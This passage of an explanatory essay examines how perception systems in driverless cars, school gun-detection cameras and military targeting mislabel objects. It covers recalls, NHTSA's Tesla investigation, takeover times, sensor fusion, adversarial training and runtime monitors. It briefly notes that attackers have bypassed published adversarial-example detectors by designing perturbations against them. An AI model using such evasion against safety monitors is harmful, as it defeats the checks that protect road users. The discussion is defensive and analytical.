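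Waymo's 2026 construction-zone recall involved different kinds of failure. In six events in Phoenix in April, its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into closed sections of freeway, which suggests a perception failure. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

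A car that moves into a closed lane to avoid something else may have labelled every cone correctly but assessed the risks badly. Better cone detection would not fix that, which may be why Waymo's planned software changes cover both avoiding construction zones and detecting when the car is already inside one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in May but had not released the new software when it filed the report on June 17.

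## When a person is meant to catch the mistake

The Waymo cars in these recalls had nobody at the wheel, but driver assistance relies on a person to correct its errors, and so do many school gun alarms and military targeting systems. For that to work, the software has to detect when its perception is unreliable and warn the person in time, and the person has to be paying attention and able to judge what is wrong. Uber's alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator.

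### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to start braking or steering when automation hands back control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, and averages in individual experiments ran from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the warning used sound or vibration than if it was only visual.

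Many of these experiments put drivers in an emergency, which makes them take over faster. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at about 70 miles per hour with no danger ahead. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds.

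Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react covers 79 metres before braking, then takes another 60 metres to stop if the car slows at 7 metres per second squared. The warning has to come at least 139 metres from the vehicle, or 4.8 seconds before the car would hit it at its original speed. A driver who takes 6.1 seconds to react needs 8.2 seconds of warning.

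In thick fog, neither the camera nor the driver can see 139 metres ahead, so a warning about the stopped vehicle would always come too late. The software has to warn about the fog as soon as the car enters it, so that the driver can slow down before an obstacle comes into view.

*"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds ahead of an obstacle. Drivers with less time decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

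### Watching a machine that seldom fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Better automation makes the problem worse by making mistakes rarer. If a car needs correcting once every 1,000 miles, a typical American driver may go a month without seeing it make a serious mistake.

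Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed drivers for a month in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*. By the end, drivers using a Volvo system that steers and controls speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample was small, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the rise in disengagement is what we would expect from Mackworth's results.

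Many cars now check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes on the road. These checks help with phone use and sleep, but they can't detect a driver who is watching the road and won't step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, because they expected the car to deal with it.

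Rare interventions also make it hard for Tesla's engineers to tell whether their software is improving. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), one speaker said of the company's test cars in Austin that "you can go many days without getting any single intervention". Ordinary drivers have far less evidence for judging the software than the engineers do.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

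For a decade, regulators have been asking Tesla how its cars detect when their vision is poor. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Model S, running the company's older Autopilot system, hit the side of a lorry's trailer. Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. Teslarati reported at the time that NHTSA had asked how the system determined that sensor input was "compromised or degraded", and how it alerted the driver.

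The current investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a Level 2 system. The table combines dates from several NHTSA documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and introduces software to detect degraded camera vision |
| November 28, 2023 | A crash with FSD engaged kills one person |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
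| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detection software |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens an investigation on the basis of four reported crashes |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation, which now covers nine crashes |
| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests |

The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this definition, a camera blinded by the sun would not count as the defect if the car recognised the problem and warned the driver early enough.

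In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". That probably isn't true of all nine crashes, since Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) mentions a pedestrian killed by a Tesla using FSD.

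The same problem can make a system lose track of an object and fail to warn anyone. If dust hides the car ahead, the software may register an empty road, as AutoVLA did when simulated dirt covered a road user. It then has no reason to brake or, unless it separately checks image quality, to issue a warning.

Tesla concluded that the updated detection software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update probably would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

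The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, refers to numerous Tesla crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. Calculating a crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars would also require the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by weather.

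### What the July letter asks

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla to break the warning down into three intervals: from an obscuring condition first coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. Any comparison with the takeover times above would require these figures. Another request asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

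The letter also includes questions about Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have wanted to reduce nuisance alerts, which are a problem for any such detector. Suppose 1% of driving time is degraded, and the detector flags 90% of that time but also 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of its alerts would be right, and drivers would learn to ignore them. But drivers have to be looking at the screen to notice a silent alert, and people in the takeover studies responded more slowly when warnings were only visual.

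NHTSA says the circumstances reported in the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In the letter, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

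In Request 4, NHTSA asks Tesla for the messages, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA calls the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would have helped, but the document's contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what it concluded.

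### Tesla's answer

Tesla says the driver remains responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the company requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Its manuals tell them to keep their hands on the wheel. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked how those instructions fitted with a feature that would promote FSD to drowsy drivers, and with a public statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". Two years earlier, NHTSA had warned in a letter quoted by InsideEVs that relaxing Autopilot's checks on drivers could make them less attentive.

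Musk told Electrek that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, but conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" removes the degradation that glare causes. If this means using the sensor's raw output, it could preserve detail that the image processor would clip, but not detail already lost because the sensor saturated.

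Much of the rest is confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data about eight reported incidents. Transport Topics reported that Bloomberg got no immediate comment when NHTSA upgraded the case.

Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA had not yet sought a recall or closed the case. So far it has raised only concerns, and the public documents do not include the images or logs that would link any one crash to what the car's cameras recorded.

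### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Security cameras allow more time for a human check because a reviewer can look at a still picture. On October 20, 2025, a reviewer caught the mistake, but a student was still handcuffed.

A 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, with an empty bag of Doritos. Omnilert software connected to the school's cameras flagged a possible gun. Omnilert said that its review team verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security department then reviewed and cancelled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon.

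The principal had not realised this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found nothing.

The software made the first error, and a human reviewer at Omnilert repeated it. A second reviewer corrected it, but the correction did not reach the person who was about to call the police. Omnilert acknowledged a false alarm but maintained that the process had worked as intended, which is true of the steps up to the cancellation. But a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alarm, and the police response should have depended on the alert's latest status.

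A rival company, ZeroEyes, whose staff also check images before sending them on, raised a similar alarm in December 2025, putting a Florida middle school into lockdown over a student carrying a clarinet. Omnilert's software has also missed a real gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself. The school district said the cameras were not positioned to give the software a good enough view of the weapon. No reviewer could have caught the error, because the software raised no alert.

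### How many alerts are false

Public figures on false alerts from gun-detection cameras are scarce. The closest come from a 2024 New York subway trial of Evolv's walk-through scanners, which use electromagnetic sensing rather than cameras. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alerts, 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of scans gave a false alert, or nearly ten false alerts for every knife found.

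Cameras that scan for guns film many people but rarely a real gun. Suppose a district has 1,000 cameras, each producing one false alert a year, and a real gun appears on one of them once in ten years. Reviewers would see 10,000 false alerts for each real one. If they wrongly passed on 1% of the false alerts, they would send police to 100 false alarms for each real gun.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of real errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A company can reduce misses by telling reviewers to forward anything doubtful, but the next person then has more false alarms to check.

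The braking rule from the last section also applies here. A small chance of a gun justifies asking someone at the school to look again, because a second look has almost no downside. Sending armed officers to a teenager can itself get someone killed, so it needs a much higher probability.

### From a label to a target

Military target recognition uses the same kinds of detector on images from drones, satellites and other sensors. Other software may combine a label such as "missile launcher" with the object's location and other intelligence, then add the object to a list of possible targets. An officer approves or rejects each target, but the list may not show that the label came from a blurred image with a score of 0.6, or what the runner-up label was.

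*Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the quality of the data behind such systems. The data a system receives in war will often differ from the data used to train and test it, because of weather, damaged sensors, unfamiliar surroundings and enemy deception. Developers can be sure that these differences will cause failures, but they can't predict which ones. For similar reasons, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict.

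Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force program had learned to find a single missile viewed at an angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to perhaps 25%, although it had appeared to be about 90% accurate. Major General Daniel Simpson said the algorithm was "confidently wrong". An officer who relied on its confidence values would have had no sign that its accuracy had fallen.

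Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's main image-recognition project, managed about 60%, and under 30% in snow. Both will have improved since, and the figures come from exercises, not strikes. Still, the gap shows why a human check has value if the person looks at the image independently.

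### Approval in a minute or less

US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording sets no minimum time for making the judgment, and too little time contributed to the best-documented failure of human approval.

On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The wrong label came from radar data about the flight path, not from an image error. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and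 did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

People can also add errors to correct data, which more accurate labels would not prevent. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them.

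The most serious recent allegations of rushed approval appeared in April 2024, when *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. By this account, Lavender used data about people's communications and contacts, so the allegations concern human approval and not image recognition.

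The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its databases are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the approval logs, which would show how long each review took and how often an officer rejected a target.

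## What corrects a wrong label before it does harm

A human reviewer is often too slow to catch a wrong label, so the system has to make most corrections itself. Extra sensors, specially trained networks and error-detecting software all help, but these safeguards tend to fail when they can go wrong for the same reason as the network they protect.

### Two sensors and a shared cause

Suppose a car's camera system and its lidar system each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same object once in a million objects. If 5% of the misses have a cause that affects both systems, such as thick smoke, both miss the same object about once in 20,000, 50 times as often. Those shared causes account for nearly all the joint misses, so a better camera would hardly help unless it also worked in conditions like smoke.

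Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general rule. If each system fails with a small probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

chance that both fail ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

If two systems each fail in 1 of 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be if the systems failed independently.

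The researchers found that this correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 pictures. Even when the two letter networks had different designs and separate training data, one misclassified about 62% of the letters that the other got wrong. Training networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate.

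Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, so their failures are probably much less correlated than that, but this is hard to prove. The researchers estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Using two independent systems would reduce that to about 52 million, but proving that they are independent enough takes roughly as many frames as the direct test.

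Like weather, sensor misalignment is a shared cause of error. Fusion software relies on the exact position and angle of each sensor, which vibration can slowly shift. If a camera has turned by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to one side, so her label may be attached to the lidar points of whatever is next to her. Possenti and colleagues call gradual drift particularly insidious because the system keeps running while its sensor readings become less and less consistent. They also warn that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

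*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a design by the failure conditions it covers rather than by how many sensors it has. For example, lidar and radar both work in the dark, but neither can detect a red light that the camera has missed.

### When one sensor drops out

Many fusion networks convert camera and lidar data into a shared top-down map of the scene, then detect objects in it. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed one sensor at a time from three such networks. The table gives average precision on the nuScenes dataset. This score, out of 100, drops when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

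| Network | Both sensors | Camera removed | Lidar removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, although its six cameras still worked normally. A detector built for cameras alone can score about 42 on the same data. BEVFusion had learned to depend on lidar, so its cameras could not serve as a backup.

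SB-BEVFusion, the researchers' own version, did better because its training included examples with only one sensor. It also skips the fusion step when a sensor is missing and uses the other sensor's data alone. This works if the software detects the failure. When both sensors kept sending data but some of it was corrupted, SB-BEVFusion retained an average of 76.8% of its score on clean data, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion.

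Another approach, proposed in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), is to build two complete, separate channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each able to drive the car if the other fails. Miller reports in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Mobileye has adopted this design for its robotaxis. The designers still have to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it will brake for false objects reported by either one, but if it brakes only when both agree, it won't brake for an obstacle that one of them misses.

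### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and has never used lidar in cars it sells. In August 2025 Elon Musk argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because of "sensor contention": "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025).

A planner can combine the evidence from sensors that disagree instead of trusting only one. Suppose the chance of an obstacle in a given stretch of road is 1 in 1,000, and the camera software, which misses 5% of obstacles, reports nothing. The chance falls to about 0.005%. If a lidar that detects 99% of obstacles and gives a false return on 0.1% of clear stretches then reports something, the chance rises to about 4.7%, far above the 0.1% at which braking became worthwhile in the earlier example. If the lidar were replaced by a crude radar that gives false returns on 10% of clear stretches,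 a report would raise the chance only to 0.05%.

Musk's argument is therefore reasonable for a noisy sensor, especially if the software lets that sensor overrule the others. Miller says Tesla's earlier radar did work as a separate stream with "hard overrides". The argument is much weaker for a sensor that rarely gives false returns. Removing a sensor also removes the disagreement between sensors without correcting the error that caused it.

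Test results partly support both sides. In the comparison published in *MambaFusion*, BEVFusion scored 64.4 with heavy noise in the camera images, while a lidar-only detector scored 59.3 on clean data, so the noisy images were still better than none. But when part of the lidar's view was missing, BEVFusion scored only 27.2, well below the 41.7 that a camera-only detector scored on clean images, so the faulty lidar made a system with good cameras perform worse than cameras alone. MambaFusion fell from 74.9 on clean data to 46.0 with the same fault, so better fusion reduces the damage but leaves much of it.

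Newer designs address Musk's question. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene, then selects the camera, the lidar or both for each object. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained a monitor for each sensor and gave less weight to sensors predicted to fail, which improved an existing detector's performance by 4.6%.

Tesla also has arguments that don't depend on contention. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, pointed out in 2019 that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for human vision, which is plainly true of signs and signals. Cameras were also far cheaper. Miller estimates that the sensors and computers on a Waymo cost more than $100,000 in 2019, compared with about $2,000 for Tesla's. The cheaper hardware was already in hundreds of thousands of cars, which gave Tesla more driving data to learn from. The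 cost argument has since weakened, because automotive lidars that cost $75,000 in 2007 cost about $500 by 2020.

### What the road record adds

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras may be enough to match human drivers. But he said weak sensing limits progress towards much safer driving, producing "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He also said Waymo's sensors are "not backups to each other" but provide different information. Waymo has invested heavily in lidar, so Dolgov's view is no more neutral than Musk's.

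Some of the best evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from Musk. Tesla's Austin robotaxi service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025. In October 2026, Tesla extended the service's closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, quotes Musk as saying that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

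Lidar would give some help with the kitten, because it needs neither ambient light nor contrast. The data in Possenti and colleagues' examples came from a lidar whose measurements are 0.1 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. At 30 metres, such a lidar would get about seven points per scan from a kitten 15 centimetres tall and 25 long. That is enough to detect an object, but gives little basis for telling a kitten from a piece of rubbish. Radar would probably help less, since a small animal reflects radio waves weakly.

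Futurism noted that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, and Waymo's 2026 recall over construction zones concerned cars on freeways. Musk was therefore also wrong to claim that contention between sensors is why "Waymos can't drive on highways".

Crash figures favour Waymo over Tesla but don't isolate the effect of Waymo's sensors, because the two companies also differ in their maps, software, service areas and years of experience. Miller cites 91% fewer serious-injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, and three crashes in about the first 7,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which are too few for a reliable rate. Electrek (2026) later estimated from its own reading of Tesla's data that the robotaxis crashed at about three times the rate of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car. Such comparisons depend heavily on which minor crashes are counted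 for each group.

A fairer test would compare the same cars with and without the extra sensor. Tesla came close to such a test when it dropped radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post report in which former employees, test drivers and others described more crashes and near misses afterwards. Their recollections are weaker evidence than measurements would be. As part of its visibility investigation, NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests it ran in poor visibility before and after the change, which could be the most informative evidence in the dispute.

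On current evidence, adding a good lidar and fusing its data well makes missed objects less likely, particularly at night. That evidence does not show how much safer the car as a whole becomes, or that cameras alone can never be good enough.

### Training on attacks

When only a camera can read an altered sign, more sensors can't help, but developers can make the network harder to fool through adversarial training. At each training step, software searches for the change to the picture, within a set limit, that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. If each search takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

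Adversarial training is still used partly because many defences that needed less computation failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made the gradient hard to calculate, for example by adding random steps, without fixing the network's underlying weakness. When the researchers approximated the gradient, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed partly, but adversarial training held up against their attacks.

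Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the road-sign tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, it raised one network's accuracy on signs with harmful shadows by 13 points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary signs by 21. If every error counts equally, the training helps overall only if more than about 62% of the signs a car encounters have such shadows. For the other network, the threshold was 43%. In the CIFAR-10 results from Crawford and colleagues, it was only about 7%, because robust training raised accuracy on images with small perturbations by nearly 80 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by six.

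Hardly any real road signs have been altered to fool a classifier, so adversarial training for cars is justified only if those signs cause much worse errors than ordinary ones. Training on fog, glare and dirt is easier to justify because every car encounters them.

Some systems gain very little from defences, even under attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite earlier research in which shadows reduced a sign classifier's accuracy to 1.8%, and adversarial training raised it only to 25.6%. A printed road patch cut a lane-centring system's accuracy to 2.5%. Compressing the image, adding noise or blurring it raised accuracy to about 3%.

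### A guarantee and its size

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the label, whereas tests can only show that known attacks fail. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its exact guarantee in 2019.

The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and classifies them all. The final label is the one that the most copies receive. Let *p*A be the share of copies with the winning label, *p*B the share with the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The label then cannot change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

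*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. The size of the perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

The formula works because a perturbation of size *d* shifts all the noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the winner's value of Φ⁻¹ falls by that amount and the runner-up's rises by it, so the two are equal when *d* equals *R*.

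With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. Switching a single pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, a perturbation of √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A perturbation of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a standard picture changes each by about three quarters of a brightness step. The two-step pattern that eliminated a margin of 2.4 in the earlier example has a size of about 3.0, which is also outside the guarantee.

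Stronger noise increases *R* but makes the picture harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise is typically half the full brightness range, enough to hide a distant pedestrian. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label for 49% of ImageNet photographs against perturbations of up to 0.5.

The method is also slow. It takes 688 copies to be 99.9% sure that *p*A is at least 0.99, even if every copy gets the same label. At 30 frames a second, the network would have to run more than 20,000 times a second.

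A certified label can still be wrong. If the network calls a pedestrian a pole in nearly every noisy copy of the image, the method certifies "pole". The guarantee also doesn't cover most physical changes. A sticker or a smear of mud easily exceeds the limit, and so does shifting a detailed picture by one pixel, because that changes so many values. Certificates are useful for proving exact properties of a network, but the provable limits are much too small to protect a car on the road.

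### Software that watches for errors

A runtime monitor estimates whether a label is trustworthy but doesn't change it. If the monitor raises an alarm, a Level 3 car can hand control to the driver, and a Level 4 car can slow down or pull over. Yatbaz and colleagues sort monitors by the evidence they use: the network's own uncertainty, an estimate of its current accuracy, inconsistencies between outputs, or its past performance in similar conditions.

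Uncertainty monitors often run several networks, or one network several times with random variations, and treat disagreement as a warning. They fail when all the runs make the same mistake, as the five stop-sign detectors did at 25 miles per hour. Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing a picture, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. These can flag an overturned lorry or an unusual animal, but they are less likely to flag a picture in which the detector has missed an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street, because nothing in the picture is unfamiliar.

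Consistency over time provides another check. If a pedestrian's track continues but the detector stops detecting her, one of the two is probably wrong. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that such checks need enough correct outputs to expose the incorrect ones. An error that persists from frame to frame, or a track that drifts slowly, may produce no inconsistency.

Kuhn's monitor was trained on recordings of failures in which an automated car had to hand control back to a human. It used camera images, planned paths and the car's motion to predict more than 86% of such failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. That is longer than the 4.8 seconds an average driver needed in the earlier takeover example.

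False alarms limit the monitor's usefulness. Suppose one ten-second stretch of driving in 1,000 leads up to a failure. The monitor would have an 86% chance of flagging that stretch, but it would also wrongly flag about 150 others, or roughly one per minute of driving. Drivers would soon ignore it. The same signal could still trigger a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as leaving a larger gap to the car in front.

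Kuhn also tried correcting errors automatically. One model picked out regions where a segmentation network had probably failed, and a second model relabelled them. The second model labelled 63% of the road users in those regions correctly. This is an improvement, since the segmentation network had mislabelled the regions, but more than a third of the road users still had a wrong label.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can design a perturbation that fools both the monitor and the network. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and bypassed all ten. A detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor is therefore weak evidence that it will work against attackers who have studied it. Detection rates for natural causes such as glare and mud are more likely to hold up in use, because those causes don't change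 in response to the monitor.

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Class-free obstacle detection divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one contains something solid. Lidar suits this well because, as Miller notes, it detects objects however unusual they look.

The software updates its estimate of whether a cell is occupied over several scans. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000, and each lidar return from the cell multiplies them by 20. The odds are 1 to 50 after one return, 2 to 5 after two and 8 to 1 after three. At ten scans a second, this takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels four metres. But the calculation assumes that each return is independent evidence. A cloud of steam from a manhole also returns light repeatedly, and by the third scan the software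 would treat it as solid.

In the Cruise crash, the software began to brake for an unidentified obstacle, but too late. Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg, but whenever it labelled her "other", it assumed that she would stay where she was. For this safeguard to work, the software must therefore also estimate an unidentified object's movement from its successive positions and assume that it may keep moving.

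Lidar also has blind spots. Possenti and colleagues list dark or absorbent materials, which send back too little light. A thin chain may also fall between the beams, and software that removes returns from the road surface can remove a low object lying on it. Without a class label, the car can't tell a cardboard box from a concrete block, so it has to brake for both. Tesla instead estimates occupied space from camera images. This also works without class labels, but glare or darkness can affect the occupancy estimate and the labels at the same time.

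### Vision-language models as a second opinion

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of pictures and text, so they may recognise objects and situations that a driving dataset lacks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) propose running one alongside the car's normal perception software and passing both outputs to the planner. They trained six such models on driving tasks, then tested them with shadows on signs, misleading patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles.

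The models withstood these attacks better than conventional networks, though by less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an average drop of under 8%, but the detailed results show an average drop of 12.7 points on signs. The introduction lists about 98% accuracy on attacked signs for the best model, NVILA-8B, while the results table gives 86%, or 91% when one model handled all three tasks. Even 86% is far above the accuracy of the conventional networks.

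The paper describes no attack designed specifically to fool the vision-language models. Many earlier defences looked equally good before anyone designed an attack against them. Open-CLIP, one of these models, was also no steadier under one-pixel shifts than the much older ResNet-50, which is a reason to doubt that the models are robust in general.

Speed has been another obstacle, since perception software should usually respond within about 100 milliseconds. The older LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per answer on a powerful data-centre processor, while NVILA took 80. Storing LLaVA's weights less precisely, a common way to fit a model onto smaller computers, increased its time to 2.2 seconds at 8 bits and 11.7 seconds at 4 bits. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 11 metres in 851 milliseconds. That delay is too long when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, but it may be acceptable for a sign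 first visible at 60 metres, because the model can answer about five times before the car reaches it.

A model like NVILA would raise few alarms if it were used to check the labels on ordinary signs. In the study, it mislabelled about 1% of these signs and the better conventional network mislabelled about 4%, so their labels would differ on at most about 5%. When they differed, the car could look again or consult its map.

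The model still depends on the same camera, however. If mud on the lens hides the pedestrian, both networks receive an image without her in it. AutoVLA planned as if the road behind the dirt were empty, despite its pretrained language model. A second model can correct a misreading of the image, but recovering what the camera failed to record takes another sensor or a later frame.

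## Which failures do the most harm

Developers can't apply every safeguard to every possible error, so safety engineers rank hazards and focus mostly on the worst ones. The car industry's usual ranking method deals with faulty parts and doesn't fit wrong labels perfectly.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the automotive industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, rates each hazard on three scales. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) explains them for city buses. Severity is the harm that could result. Exposure is the likelihood that the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or someone else could avert the harm.

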